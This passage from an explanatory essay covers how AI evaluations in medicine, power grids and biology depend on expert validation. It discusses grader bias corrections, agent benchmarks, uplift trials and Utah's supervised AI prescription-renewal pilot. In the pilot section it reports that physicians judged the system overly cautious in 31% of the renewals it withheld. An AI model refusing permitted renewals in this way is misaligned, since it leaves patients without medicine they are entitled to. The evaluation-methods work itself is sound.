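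The other reading is that physicians still set the standard. A high score means a response did much of what physicians had decided a good response should do. The system met that standard more fully than individual physicians did, perhaps partly because a physician writing to a colleague leaves out what both of them know. If the rubrics contain a misconception, a system gains points by repeating it, as it would with a wrong answer key.

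The score also depends on the grader, GPT-5.4, the same model that ChatGPT for Clinicians uses. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested their own medical system, which runs on Google's Gemini models, with two graders. It scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an earlier version, showing the system the whole conversation instead of only the last message raised its score by 5 to 6 points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, which develops the system, so they have an interest in the comparison with OpenAI.

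The test also deducts about 3 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. Cruz and Rey-Blanco shortened their system's average response from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which reduced the deduction by about 4.7 points. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the score rose by only 1.1 points, so the cut probably removed content worth about 3.6 points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the score fell by 1.9 points.

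Effects of this size could explain the basic GPT-5.4's 4-point lead over physicians, but they are less likely to explain the 15-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians. Even the larger lead does not show that its advice is safer than a physician's, because Farrow and colleagues found that serious errors can leave scores on this test unchanged. A long response may earn more points and still contain a dangerous sentence that no criterion covers.

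The two readings are compatible, since a group of physicians can set a sound standard that few of them meet when working alone. An evaluator could therefore pick cases where the system and a physician gave conflicting advice, hide who wrote which response, and ask several specialists to settle each conflict using the relevant sources. The specialists should also look for dangers the rubric doesn't cover. Outsiders can't yet do this for HealthBench Professional's published comparison, because OpenAI has not released the individual responses.

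## Correcting automated grades with a small expert sample

Specialists have time to read a few hundred responses, while a model grader can mark thousands. An evaluator can use the expert marks to measure how far off the grader's average is, and then correct that average.

### Adding back the average mistake

The best-known way to do this is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for any study with many cheap machine predictions and few trusted measurements. The grader marks every response with 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. Experts mark a random sample in the same way, ideally without seeing the grader's marks. Then

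corrected rate = grader's average on all *N* responses + average of (expert − grader) on the *n* responses in the sample.

Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the difference estimator. It requires no assumptions about how the grader works, because the grader's average error on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all responses. A poor grader makes the result less precise but does not bias it.

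The standard error, which measures how far the result typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

standard error = √(V(expert − grader) / *n* + V(grader) / *N*),

where V is the variance. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected rate.

Suppose a grader flags 8% of an assistant's 10,000 responses as unsafe, and engineers read a random 400.

| | Engineers: unsafe | Engineers: safe |
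|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 28 | 4 |
| Grader passes | 12 | 356 |

The grader missed 12 unsafe responses and raised 4 false alarms, so it understates the unsafe rate by 8/400, or 2 percentage points. Adding this to the grader's 8% gives a corrected rate of 10%. The grader and the experts disagree on 4% of the sample, so the variance of the difference between their marks is 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0396. The variance of the grader's marks is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The standard error is therefore √(0.0396/400 + 0.0736/10,000), or 1.03 points, and the interval runs from about 8% to 12%.

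The engineers' 400 marks alone would also give an estimate of 10%, but with an interval of about 7% to 13%. Without the grader, engineers would have to read about 850 responses to get the narrower interval. The grader therefore saves them from reading roughly 450 responses, which would take about 37 hours at five minutes each.

Automatically grading more responses would add little. With a million automated grades instead of 10,000, the 400 expert labels would be worth about 910, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small expert sample.

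#### Giving a poor grader less weight

With a poor grader, the basic formula can be worse than using no grader. GPT-5, the strictest grader in Ren's comparison on HealthBench, marked 37.6% of items as not met, while physicians marked 14.8%. With so many false alarms, the difference between grader and physician varies more than the physicians' marks do. An evaluator using the basic formula with this grader would need about 80% more physician labels than one using no grader.

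*PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the grader's marks by a weight that the evaluator calculates from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives the basic formula. The calculated weight is essentially never worse than either. For GPT-5 in Ren's data, the best weight is about 0.28, and using the grader reduces the number of labels needed by about 15%. In the engineers' example, the best weight is about 0.81, which makes the 400 labels as informative as about 900 labels, up from about 850.

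The expert sample also has to be separate from the data used to develop the grader. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that confidence intervals come out too narrow if the data used for the correction also trained the predictor. A developer who rewrites the grader's instructions until its grades match the engineers' 400 marks has the same problem, and needs a fresh expert sample for the correction.

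### Correcting by miss and false-alarm rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In terms of unsafe responses,

corrected rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate).

The miss rate is the share of unsafe responses that the grader passes, here 12 of 40, or 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that it flags, here 4 of 360, or 1.1%. The formula gives (0.080 − 0.011) / (1 − 0.300 − 0.011), which is again 10%.

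Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a wider interval this time, about 7.4% to 12.6%. The method uses the sample only to estimate the grader's error rates and doesn't use the sample's own unsafe rate of 10%.

The error-rate formula is more accurate than adding a fixed difference when the failure rate changes. If an update makes the assistant unsafe in 20% of responses and the grader's two error rates stay the same, the grader will flag 14.9%. Adding the old difference of 2 points gives 16.9%, which is too low, while the formula still gives 20%. An evaluator who cannot get new expert labels for every update therefore has a reason to prefer the formula.

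Lee and colleagues also calculate how to divide the expert labels. In the example, the best split for measuring the error rates is about 125 unsafe and 275 safe responses, which would narrow the interval to about 8% to 12%. But nobody knows which responses are unsafe until an expert has read them, so the evaluator would need a labelled collection from earlier work or errors planted on purpose.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If the grader misses 5% of planted errors but 30% of real ones, and the evaluator uses the 5% figure, the formula gives a corrected rate of 7.3%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 8%.

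### Error rates from the wrong model

Reusing one set of grader error rates for every model can make a comparison between models less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points, which wrongly ruled out a Gemma lead.

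The cause is the formula's denominator, 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose marks carry no information. The formula divides any error in the borrowed rates by *J*, so the error grows as the grader gets worse. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so error rates from one model's answers could not be used for the other's.

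The *PPI++* method, used with separate expert labels for each model, correctly identified which model was ahead. But it estimated a lead of 14.9 points, about three times the true lead, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. With a grader this weak, an evaluator should probably make no claim about a small difference between models.

Sharing one correction between models can mislead even when the grader's *J* looks similar for both. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in *J* between the two models, which were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 3 to 16 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates and *J* separately for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim when *J* is low or differs between models.

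The false-alarm rate needs the most care in a safety evaluation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that when failures are rare, a mistake in this rate biases the result much more than an equal mistake in the miss rate. In the engineers' example, suppose a new assistant still fails 10% of the time, but the grader's true miss rate on it is 32% instead of 30%. Correcting with the old rates then gives an estimated failure rate of 9.7%. If instead the true false-alarm rate is 3.1% rather than 1.1%, the estimate is 12.6%. The second estimate is off by nine times as much because there are nine safe responses for every unsafe one.

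Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the expert labels make plausible. In a test on unsafe replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, the average squared error was around 9% lower than with the best existing methods. If the plausible range is wrong, the estimate may be biased in a way that more data will not fix. Accepting that risk is reasonable with 50 expert labels, but less so with 2,000.

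### Why correction can at best halve the expert labels

If an automated grader is no more accurate than the model it marks, correcting its grades with an expert sample can at best halve the number of expert labels needed for a given precision, however many responses the grader marks. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that this limit applies to any such correction in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

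The proof covers yes-or-no marks, a random expert sample and methods that are unbiased whatever the grader's error rates are. It also assumes that the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the experts pass the model's responses. For example, if experts pass 90% of a model's responses, the limit applies to any grader that agrees with them between 50% and 90% of the time.

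Suppose, at the edge of that range, that the assistant fails on 10% of responses and the grader is wrong on 10%. At best, the grader catches every failure and all its errors are false alarms. It then flags 20% of the responses, and half of those are actually unsafe.

The 80% of responses that the grader doesn't flag are certainly safe, so they add no variance. Each flagged response has a 50% chance of being unsafe, which gives a variance of 0.25. Averaged over all responses, the variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Without the grader, it would be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because 10% of all responses are unsafe. The number of expert labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so experts would need 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 times as many labels without the grader.

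For a failure rate *f*, the same steps leave a variance of *f*/2 instead of *f*(1 − *f*), so each expert label is worth 2(1 − *f*) labels used without the grader. This value stays below 2 but approaches it as failures become rare. Graders that make the same number of errors but of different kinds do worse. When 10% of responses fail, a grader that passes every response is also wrong on only 10%, but its marks do not reduce the variance at all.

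More generally, an expert label combined with unlimited automated grades is worth at most 1 / (1 − *ρ*²) expert labels used alone, where *ρ* is the correlation between the experts' marks and the grader's. In the engineers' example, the maximum is 2.4. The factor-of-two limit does not apply there because the grader is wrong on 4% of responses and the assistant on 10%. But if the assistant improves and the grader's miss and false-alarm rates stay the same, the advantage disappears.

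| Assistant's failure rate | Responses the grader marks wrongly | Most that one expert label can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 2.4 labels |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.1 labels |
| 2% | 1.7% | 1.6 labels |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.4 labels |

Actual savings are often smaller than the limit. By the same formula, the five graders in Ren's comparison would make each physician label worth only 1.2 to 1.3 labels. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, on general-knowledge questions and chatbot comparisons, the value stayed below 2 except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and both the graders and the models they grade are far better today.

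The most promising way around the limit is to make grading easier than the task. An outage assistant has to find a safe plan, but a grader that has the N-1 results only has to check the plan against them. A rubric written by physicians can help a medical grader in the same way, though not with dangers the rubric omits. Dorner and colleagues also found that graders were more useful when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Even then, a grader weaker than the model less than doubled the effective size of the expert sample.

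### When the grades cannot reveal the bias

Some developers try to remove a grader's bias without expert labels. They often target the preference for long answers in tests where the grader picks the better of two answers. They fit a statistical model to the grader's choices to estimate a quality score for each answer and a separate bonus for length.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an automated grader's choices between answers are not enough to tell whether long answers win because of their length or because they are better. In the statistical model, raising the quality of every long answer by some amount and lowering the length bonus by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. A "debiased" score computed from these choices depends on the method's assumption that quality and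 length are unrelated.

That assumption is doubtful in medicine. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so a longer answer may well be safer because it includes the step that a shorter one leaves out. A correction for length would then penalise the safer answer.

Xu and colleagues offer two ways to correct bias in automated grades. In the first, trusted judges label a few answers, and the evaluator applies a correction only if it brings the automated grades closer to those labels. With at least ten labelled answers, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 decisions, though the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 6%. In the second, the evaluator writes the same content in a short and a long version, so any preference between them must be bias. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer version whenever the content was equally good. In a specialised field, an expert would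 have to confirm that the longer version adds nothing of substance, since one extra clause about a relay could change the advice.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes a different approach, which limits how much a known bias can affect the scores. The method reformats responses without changing their meaning and measures how much the grader's scores change. It then compresses the scores and adds random noise, so that reformatting rarely shifts the result by more than a chosen amount. This needs no experts, but it protects only against biases that the evaluator can measure. A grader that overlooks the same overdose in every format would pass the test, because reformatting would not change its scores.

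### Choosing what the experts read

If experts read only the responses the grader flagged, they would never see the unsafe ones it missed, which are 30% of all unsafe responses in the engineers' example.

Splitting the reading equally between flagged and passed responses is not ideal either. If the engineers read 200 of each and the evaluator weights the results by group size, the margin of error is about 2.3 points, compared with 2.0 for 400 random responses. Only 8% of all responses are flagged, so the extra reading in that group does little to reduce the margin of error.

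If the grader reports its confidence, the engineers can better choose which responses to read. Suppose it passes 9,200 responses, 1,200 of them with low confidence, and 20% of those 1,200 are unsafe, compared with 0.75% of the other 8,000. The engineers could read about 75 flagged responses, 135 low-confidence passes and 190 confident ones. The margin would then fall to about 1.5 points with the same 400 labels. In Shen and colleagues' tests with few expert labels, grouping responses by the grader's confidence cut the average squared error by more than 30%.

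The engineers still have to read a random sample of the confident passes. If the engineers skipped these responses, the evaluator would have to assume none were unsafe, but in this example 60 are.

An evaluator may instead want to know how closely a grader's scores follow the experts', for example to decide whether to use it. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects the sample for this purpose with the help of other models, which first score every response. A program then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which the grader's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. The experts read only that subset.

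Compared with random samples, this method reduced the average error of the estimated agreement by 18.7%, and the researchers calculate that it needs 32.5% fewer expert labels. On one medical dataset, this saved $1,041.67. But the estimate is no longer unbiased, and the method works only if agreement between models predicts agreement with experts well. If all the models overlook the same drug interaction, their scores give no reason to choose a subset that includes it.

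### Errors that remain after correction

Prediction-powered inference estimates the rate that the experts would have found if they had read every response. If the engineers all overlook one unsafe approval in five, perhaps because they assume the wrong relay setting at the far end of a line, the true rate in the example is 12.5%. The corrected rate is still 10%, and its interval of 8% to 12% excludes the true rate. A larger sample would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 10%.

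The responses the experts actually grade must also be a random sample. Suppose the engineers are busy and skip the long responses, which make up a fifth of the total. If the grader's rate is 1 point too low on short responses and 6 points too low on long ones, the correction should be 2 points, but the engineers' sample gives 1. An evaluator can guard against this by drawing the sample before anyone sees the responses and reporting how many the experts did not finish.

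Nor can any correction make up for unrealistic test cases, such as a set with no rescheduled outage.

Severe errors may be too rare for the sample to contain any. If an assistant makes one in every 2,000 responses, there should be about five among 10,000, but a random sample of 400 will contain none 82% of the time. If that happens, and the grader misses all five and raises no false alarms, its averages over the full set and the sample are both zero, and so is the correction. The standard error is also zero, because the formula estimates it from disagreements between the grader and the experts in the sample. The corrected rate is then exactly 0% with no uncertainty, although by the 3/*n* rule a sample of 400 with no severe errors is compatible with a rate of up to 0.75%.

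## Simulators and measured outcomes

Correcting automated grades can't remove a mistake that all the experts share. In some fields, an evaluator can avoid relying on opinions by calculating what would happen if someone followed a response, or by letting people act on it and measuring the result.

### PowerAgentBench-SS and the 39-bus grid

Power systems suit this approach because physical laws determine how much power each line carries. A program called a power-flow solver can calculate these flows from the generation, demand and connections, and an evaluator can compare them with the lines' limits.

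*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses such a solver to test AI agents, which are language models that work through a task with software tools. The tasks concern contingencies, meaning the loss of a component such as a line. At the easier level, an agent checks a list of single contingencies for overloads and proposes remedies. At the harder level, several components fail at once, and there may be too many combinations to check them all.

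The published results come from the harder level, on a standard test grid with 39 buses, the points where lines, generators or customers connect. The agent has to find the most damaging pairs of failures among 46 lines and transformers, which form 1,035 pairs. It may calculate the effects of only 80 pairs and report 20.

The agent has six tools. One summarizes the grid, and two rank pairs of lines by quick estimates, one using the load on the two lines before they fail and the other approximating the flows afterwards. The remaining tools calculate the effects of losing a chosen pair, adjust the generators to relieve overloads, and submit the report.

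A program hidden from the agent then calculates the results for all 1,035 pairs and compares the worst 20 with the report. The agent gets no points for a fluent explanation, and testing another agent takes no expert time.

The scoring also takes into account whether an agent calculated the dangerous pairs it reports. Pairs it didn't calculate count towards its ordinary score but not its evidence-backed score. This matters in a control room, where nobody could tell a lucky guess from a finding. One simple program in the comparison submits the top 20 pairs from the load ranking without calculating any, so its evidence-backed score is zero however many are right.

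The table gives averages over eight versions of the grid, converted from the published percentages.

| Agent | Pairs calculated | Worst 20 pairs: calculated | Worst 20 pairs: calculated and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: check the most heavily loaded pairs | 80 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Random choice | 80 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Command-R | 19 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
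| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A simple rule beat every language model, although GPT-5.5 could have followed the same rule with its tools. Command-R found some of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs. No language model tried to relieve the overloads. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026.

GPT-5.5's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.3 pairs, compared with 0.5 for the simple rule on the same eight versions, so most of the variation probably came from the model's choices rather than from the grid. A utility would need to test such an agent many times before relying on it.

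### What engineers still have to decide

#### Which limits count

A solver compares each flow with whatever limit someone has entered. With E.ON Netz's 2006 limit for the line, a solver would have shown no violation at a current high enough to trip RWE's relay.

The 39-bus test checks only for overloads. It uses a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage limits and reactive power, which helps maintain voltage. An agent could therefore get full marks and still miss a failure that causes voltage collapse. Mylonas and colleagues warn that the test does not replace a full security analysis.

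#### Which violations matter most

The severity of a pair is the sum of its overloads, relative to the lines' emergency limits, plus a penalty if the pair cuts off part of the grid. No solver can establish the right size for this penalty, which determines whether isolating a small town ranks above overloading three major lines.

The designers also had to define "dangerous", and for this test they chose the worst 5% of pairs, or 52. The number of dangerous pairs is therefore the same on a quiet night as on an evening when the grid is strained. An agent may report only 20 pairs, so even a perfect one would leave out 32 of the 52, a "false-safe" rate of 62%. The framework also allows "dangerous" to be defined by whether operating limits are broken, which an engineer would find easier to defend.

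#### Which operating points are realistic

The eight versions have the same network but slightly different demand and generation. The average severity of the worst 20 pairs hardly changes between them, with a standard deviation of about 0.4% of the mean. Either the eight versions are nearly identical, or the fixed penalty for cutting off part of the grid makes up most of the severity.

The severity score fell by only 8% when a simple program adjusted the generators, which also fits the second explanation. Changing a generator's output cannot reconnect an isolated part of the grid, so a score dominated by the penalty would barely change. An engineer would want to know which explanation is right before using the score to compare remedies.

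Real operating points vary much more than those generated by random changes to demand. Such changes may never produce the combinations of outages and flows that grid operators know can occur, like those on the evening of the 2006 blackout.

#### Whether a small grid can stand for a large one

With 80 calculations, an agent can check 8% of the pairs on the test grid. A grid with 10,000 lines and transformers has about 50 million pairs, so 80 calculations would cover almost none of them. An agent that searches the test grid well may not have a workable method for the larger one.

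*Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review from a Chinese grid research institute, argues that experts should keep authority over critical assumptions, safety limits and final conclusions. It points out that code can run without errors but still solve a different problem from the one intended, for example because a constraint is missing or the model's connections are wrong.

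### When a simulation fails

A power-flow calculation describes a grid in a steady state, whereas *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on how a grid behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. Here too, the simulator's output needs interpretation, because a failed run may mean that the real grid would become unstable, or may result from a wrong parameter or a numerical problem in the software.

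In one task, agents repaired a computer model of a solar plant that had failed all eight quality tests. They could change four controller settings and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 each succeeded in all ten runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

The three models typically arrived at different settings, some differing by more than a factor of two. All of these settings can pass the tests, but a real solar plant has only one set. If the repaired model's settings don't match the plant's, planners will study behaviour that differs from the real plant's. Someone has to compare the model with the equipment, or change the equipment to match the model.

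In another task, agents had to pick the most dangerous of ten short circuits. The severity score averages voltage violations over time and across all buses, so a short circuit can score low despite causing serious local problems. One short circuit pushed one bus down to 66% of its normal voltage and another bus up to 116%, yet scored only 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1. A planner looking at the whole grid might accept that score, but the owner of a factory at the first bus would not.

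An engineer should also check whether the scores are plausible. In the published results, adding a second stabilising device appears to raise the severity from 0.084 to 0.932, although the highest and lowest voltages change only slightly. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

### Measuring what people achieve with AI

An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without AI. Researchers can use one to find out whether a beginner with a chatbot will succeed in a laboratory, which no solver can predict.

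*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public study of this kind in a physical laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Laboratory instruments measured the results against set thresholds, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

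Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of three tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). On the easiest of the three tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would complete the sequence without AI and 27% with it. Measuring the outcome corrected their forecast, which expert grading could not have done.

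But so few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect. The results are compatible with AI dividing the success rate by four or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Experts also had to decide what counted as success. The researchers lowered the threshold for one task to a fifth of its original value after the trial ended, but before they learned who had used AI. Making the change before they knew this protects the comparison between the groups, though the absolute success rates still depend on the threshold.

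#### Why the AI did not help more

A low success rate can have several causes. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill.

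The notebooks showed that many participants had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

The models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The difference between planning errors and poor manual technique matters for forecasting, because better advice can prevent the first but may do little for the second. The instruments could measure who succeeded, but experts had to read the notebooks to find out why the others failed.

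The result also depends on what the participants have to produce. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. An evaluator who used that figure to forecast laboratory success would have greatly overestimated the effect of the 2025 models.

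#### Studies in which experts grade the outcome

AI developers also report uplift studies, but often nobody carries out the work, so experts judge the results. NOHARM's randomized study similarly scored doctors' plans rather than their patients' recovery.

In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), an outside company selected 120 prompts and had three experts score each of the model's responses. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. No novices took part, so the scores measure the quality of the answers rather than how much they would help someone.

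Amazon's next study, reported in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), was much larger, with nearly 800 participants. Amazon judged the model to be below its overall danger threshold, but found meaningful uplift in one of four weapons domains and added safeguards there. The improvement was in planning, so experts presumably had to judge the plans. Amazon published no success rates or group sizes, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was or how firmly the study rules out uplift in the other three domains.

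In a trial comparing its Beam model with Kimi K3, Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours each to write a plan using one of the two models. One expert marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria that other experts had helped write. The criteria left out several key points so that they could not help anyone cause harm, which means a plan could score well and still lack something essential.

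Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one participant accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

The low scores are some evidence for that, but the trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift. It was also very small. If one of ten participants scores above zero, the true share of people who would do so could plausibly be as high as 39%. The company acknowledges that the sample was small and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

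### Supervised first use in medicine

In medicine, developers can let a system handle real cases while clinicians check its early decisions. Utah tried this in 2026 with a system from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not allow AI to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene.

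*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a programme covering 192 drugs for chronic conditions, in which physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients. That averages fewer than two patients per drug. Healthesystems adds that physicians check these renewals before they reach a pharmacy, but review the next 1,000 patients' renewals only afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports a stricter first phase, with 250 reviewed renewals for each category of medication, followed by checks on a random 10%.

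A physician can prevent harm by checking a prescription renewal before it is issued, but by the time of a later check the patient may have already taken the drug.

#### What the physicians found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It withheld renewal in the other 28%, and physicians considered it overly cautious in 31% of these. If the percentages cover all cases, the physicians and the system agreed on about 85% of decisions. At launch, Doctronic had told Fortune that its system matched clinicians 99.2% of the time.

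The company also reports that 97% of recommended renewals were appropriate according to either the first or a second physician. Any disagreement between the two therefore counts in the system's favour. A second physician reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, but apparently not those the first had approved, some of which might also have failed a second review.

The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system's questions did not cover a new symptom, the physicians may have had no way to know that something was missing. An outside physician could find such omissions by speaking to a random sample of the patients.

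In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the programme's immediate suspension and said it had learned of the partnership only after the launch. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board and begun an independent review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October three other companies had pilots in the state and two large health systems had joined.

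### Rare harms and late outcomes

Supervised use with real patients is more realistic than any written test case, but it doesn't make serious errors more frequent. If the system makes one serious error in every 2,000 renewals, physicians who review 250 have an 88% chance of seeing none. If they then check a random 10%, they need about 6,000 reviews, by the 3/n rule, for a 95% chance of seeing one. By then the system will have handled 60,000 renewals and made about 30 serious errors.

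About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but cautioned that it was too early for firm conclusions. A patient whose kidneys slowly deteriorate on a renewed drug may not connect the two, and would then have no reason to report anything.

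A hospital admission after an AI renews a prescription does not show that the AI caused it, because patients whose physicians renew their prescriptions also become ill. Researchers need a comparison group to isolate the AI's effect. If 2% of patients would normally be admitted within a year and the AI raised this to 2.5%, a trial would need about 14,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The first two phases in Utah cover 1,250 patients and have no comparison group.

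The system may also change before anyone has measured the outcomes. Doctronic says it can adjust its system to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. The earlier reviews would then describe a system that patients no longer use. The change might help patients who would otherwise run out of medicine, but it could also let through some renewals that needed a physician.

Where simulators exist, they avoid both problems, since an engineer can black out a model grid a thousand times in an afternoon. Medicine has no comparable model of a patient, but researchers can instead count earlier and more common events, such as a prescription renewed without a necessary blood test. A physician still has to decide which events to count, because a missed potassium test can be dangerous with one blood pressure drug and matter little with another.

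## Which claims hold without expert validation

How much expert input an evaluator needs depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Expert judgement plays a part even in measured outcomes, but some results can be trusted without an expert's approval.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra needs little further evidence, but the claim that it reasons as well as a human expert needs much more, because human reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability. Stanford HAI's version for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*, reduces this to asking what someone claims, what they tested and what evidence connects the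 two.

A utility that accepts the claim "this assistant is safe for planning outages" has to assume, among other things, that the test cases resembled real requests and that the grader noticed dangerous advice. In industries such as nuclear power and railways, engineers write a safety case, which uses evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Writing down the assumptions behind such an argument lets readers challenge them one at a time and helps evaluators see which ones only a domain expert could test.

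Salaudeen and colleagues also point out that a measurement too weak for one claim can still support a narrower one. The table lists six claims, ordered by how much expert input they need. The last column gives wording that an evaluator can defend if no expert took part.

| Claim | Least expert input | Wording that holds without it |
|---|---|---|
| The system produced this response | None | "This version gave this response to this prompt on 3 June." |
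| It broke a rule that a machine can check | One expert checks the rule and its figures | "In 12 of 500 cases, the current exceeded the limit we entered." |
| System A does better than system B | Experts read a random sample from both, without knowing which is which | "Our grader flagged 6.0% of A's responses and 6.4% of B's." |
| It errs at this rate | Experts mark a random sample, usually a few hundred responses | "Our grader flagged 8% of the responses to these cases." |
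| Its errors are of this severity | Several experts independently rate each kind of error | "The response recommended ten times the maximum dose in the formulary." |
| It is safe enough for this use | Experts take part in every step, including supervised first use | "We found no rule violations in 1,000 cases and did not assess safety in use." |

### Responses and broken rules

An evaluator can show that a system gave a particular response without help from a cardiologist or engineer, as long as the record includes the prompt and the system's version and settings. People who publish a response usually imply more, for instance that it is typical or that it is wrong. An evaluator can test whether it is typical by repeating the prompt 50 times, but this doesn't show whether it is wrong.

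A program can check whether the current on a power line exceeds its limit, or whether a dose exceeds the maximum in a formulary, the official list of drugs and their doses. The expert's job is to check whether the rule fits the case. An engineer can correct a wrong limit like E.ON Netz's by asking the owners at both ends of the line for their relay settings, and every later test can use the corrected limit. Rules can also be too strict, since a patient with long-standing cancer pain may need a dose of morphine that would be dangerous for someone new to the drug.

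The literal claim is true in both examples, because it only states whether the current or the dose exceeded the limit in the program. But readers may assume that every violation is dangerous or, worse, that a system without violations is safe.

### How a comparison can reverse

When a grader marks two systems, A and B, its mistakes cancel out in the comparison if it treats both alike. Evaluators often take this cancellation for granted. But if the grader misses twice as large a share of A's errors as of B's, and raises no false alarms, it understates A's error rate by twice the percentage by which it understates B's.

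| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 8% |
| Share of errors the grader misses | 40% | 20% |
| Error rate the grader reports | 6.0% | 6.4% |

The worse system now looks safer, and more test cases would not correct this. With about 28,000 responses from each system, the 0.4-point difference in favor of the worse system would become statistically significant.

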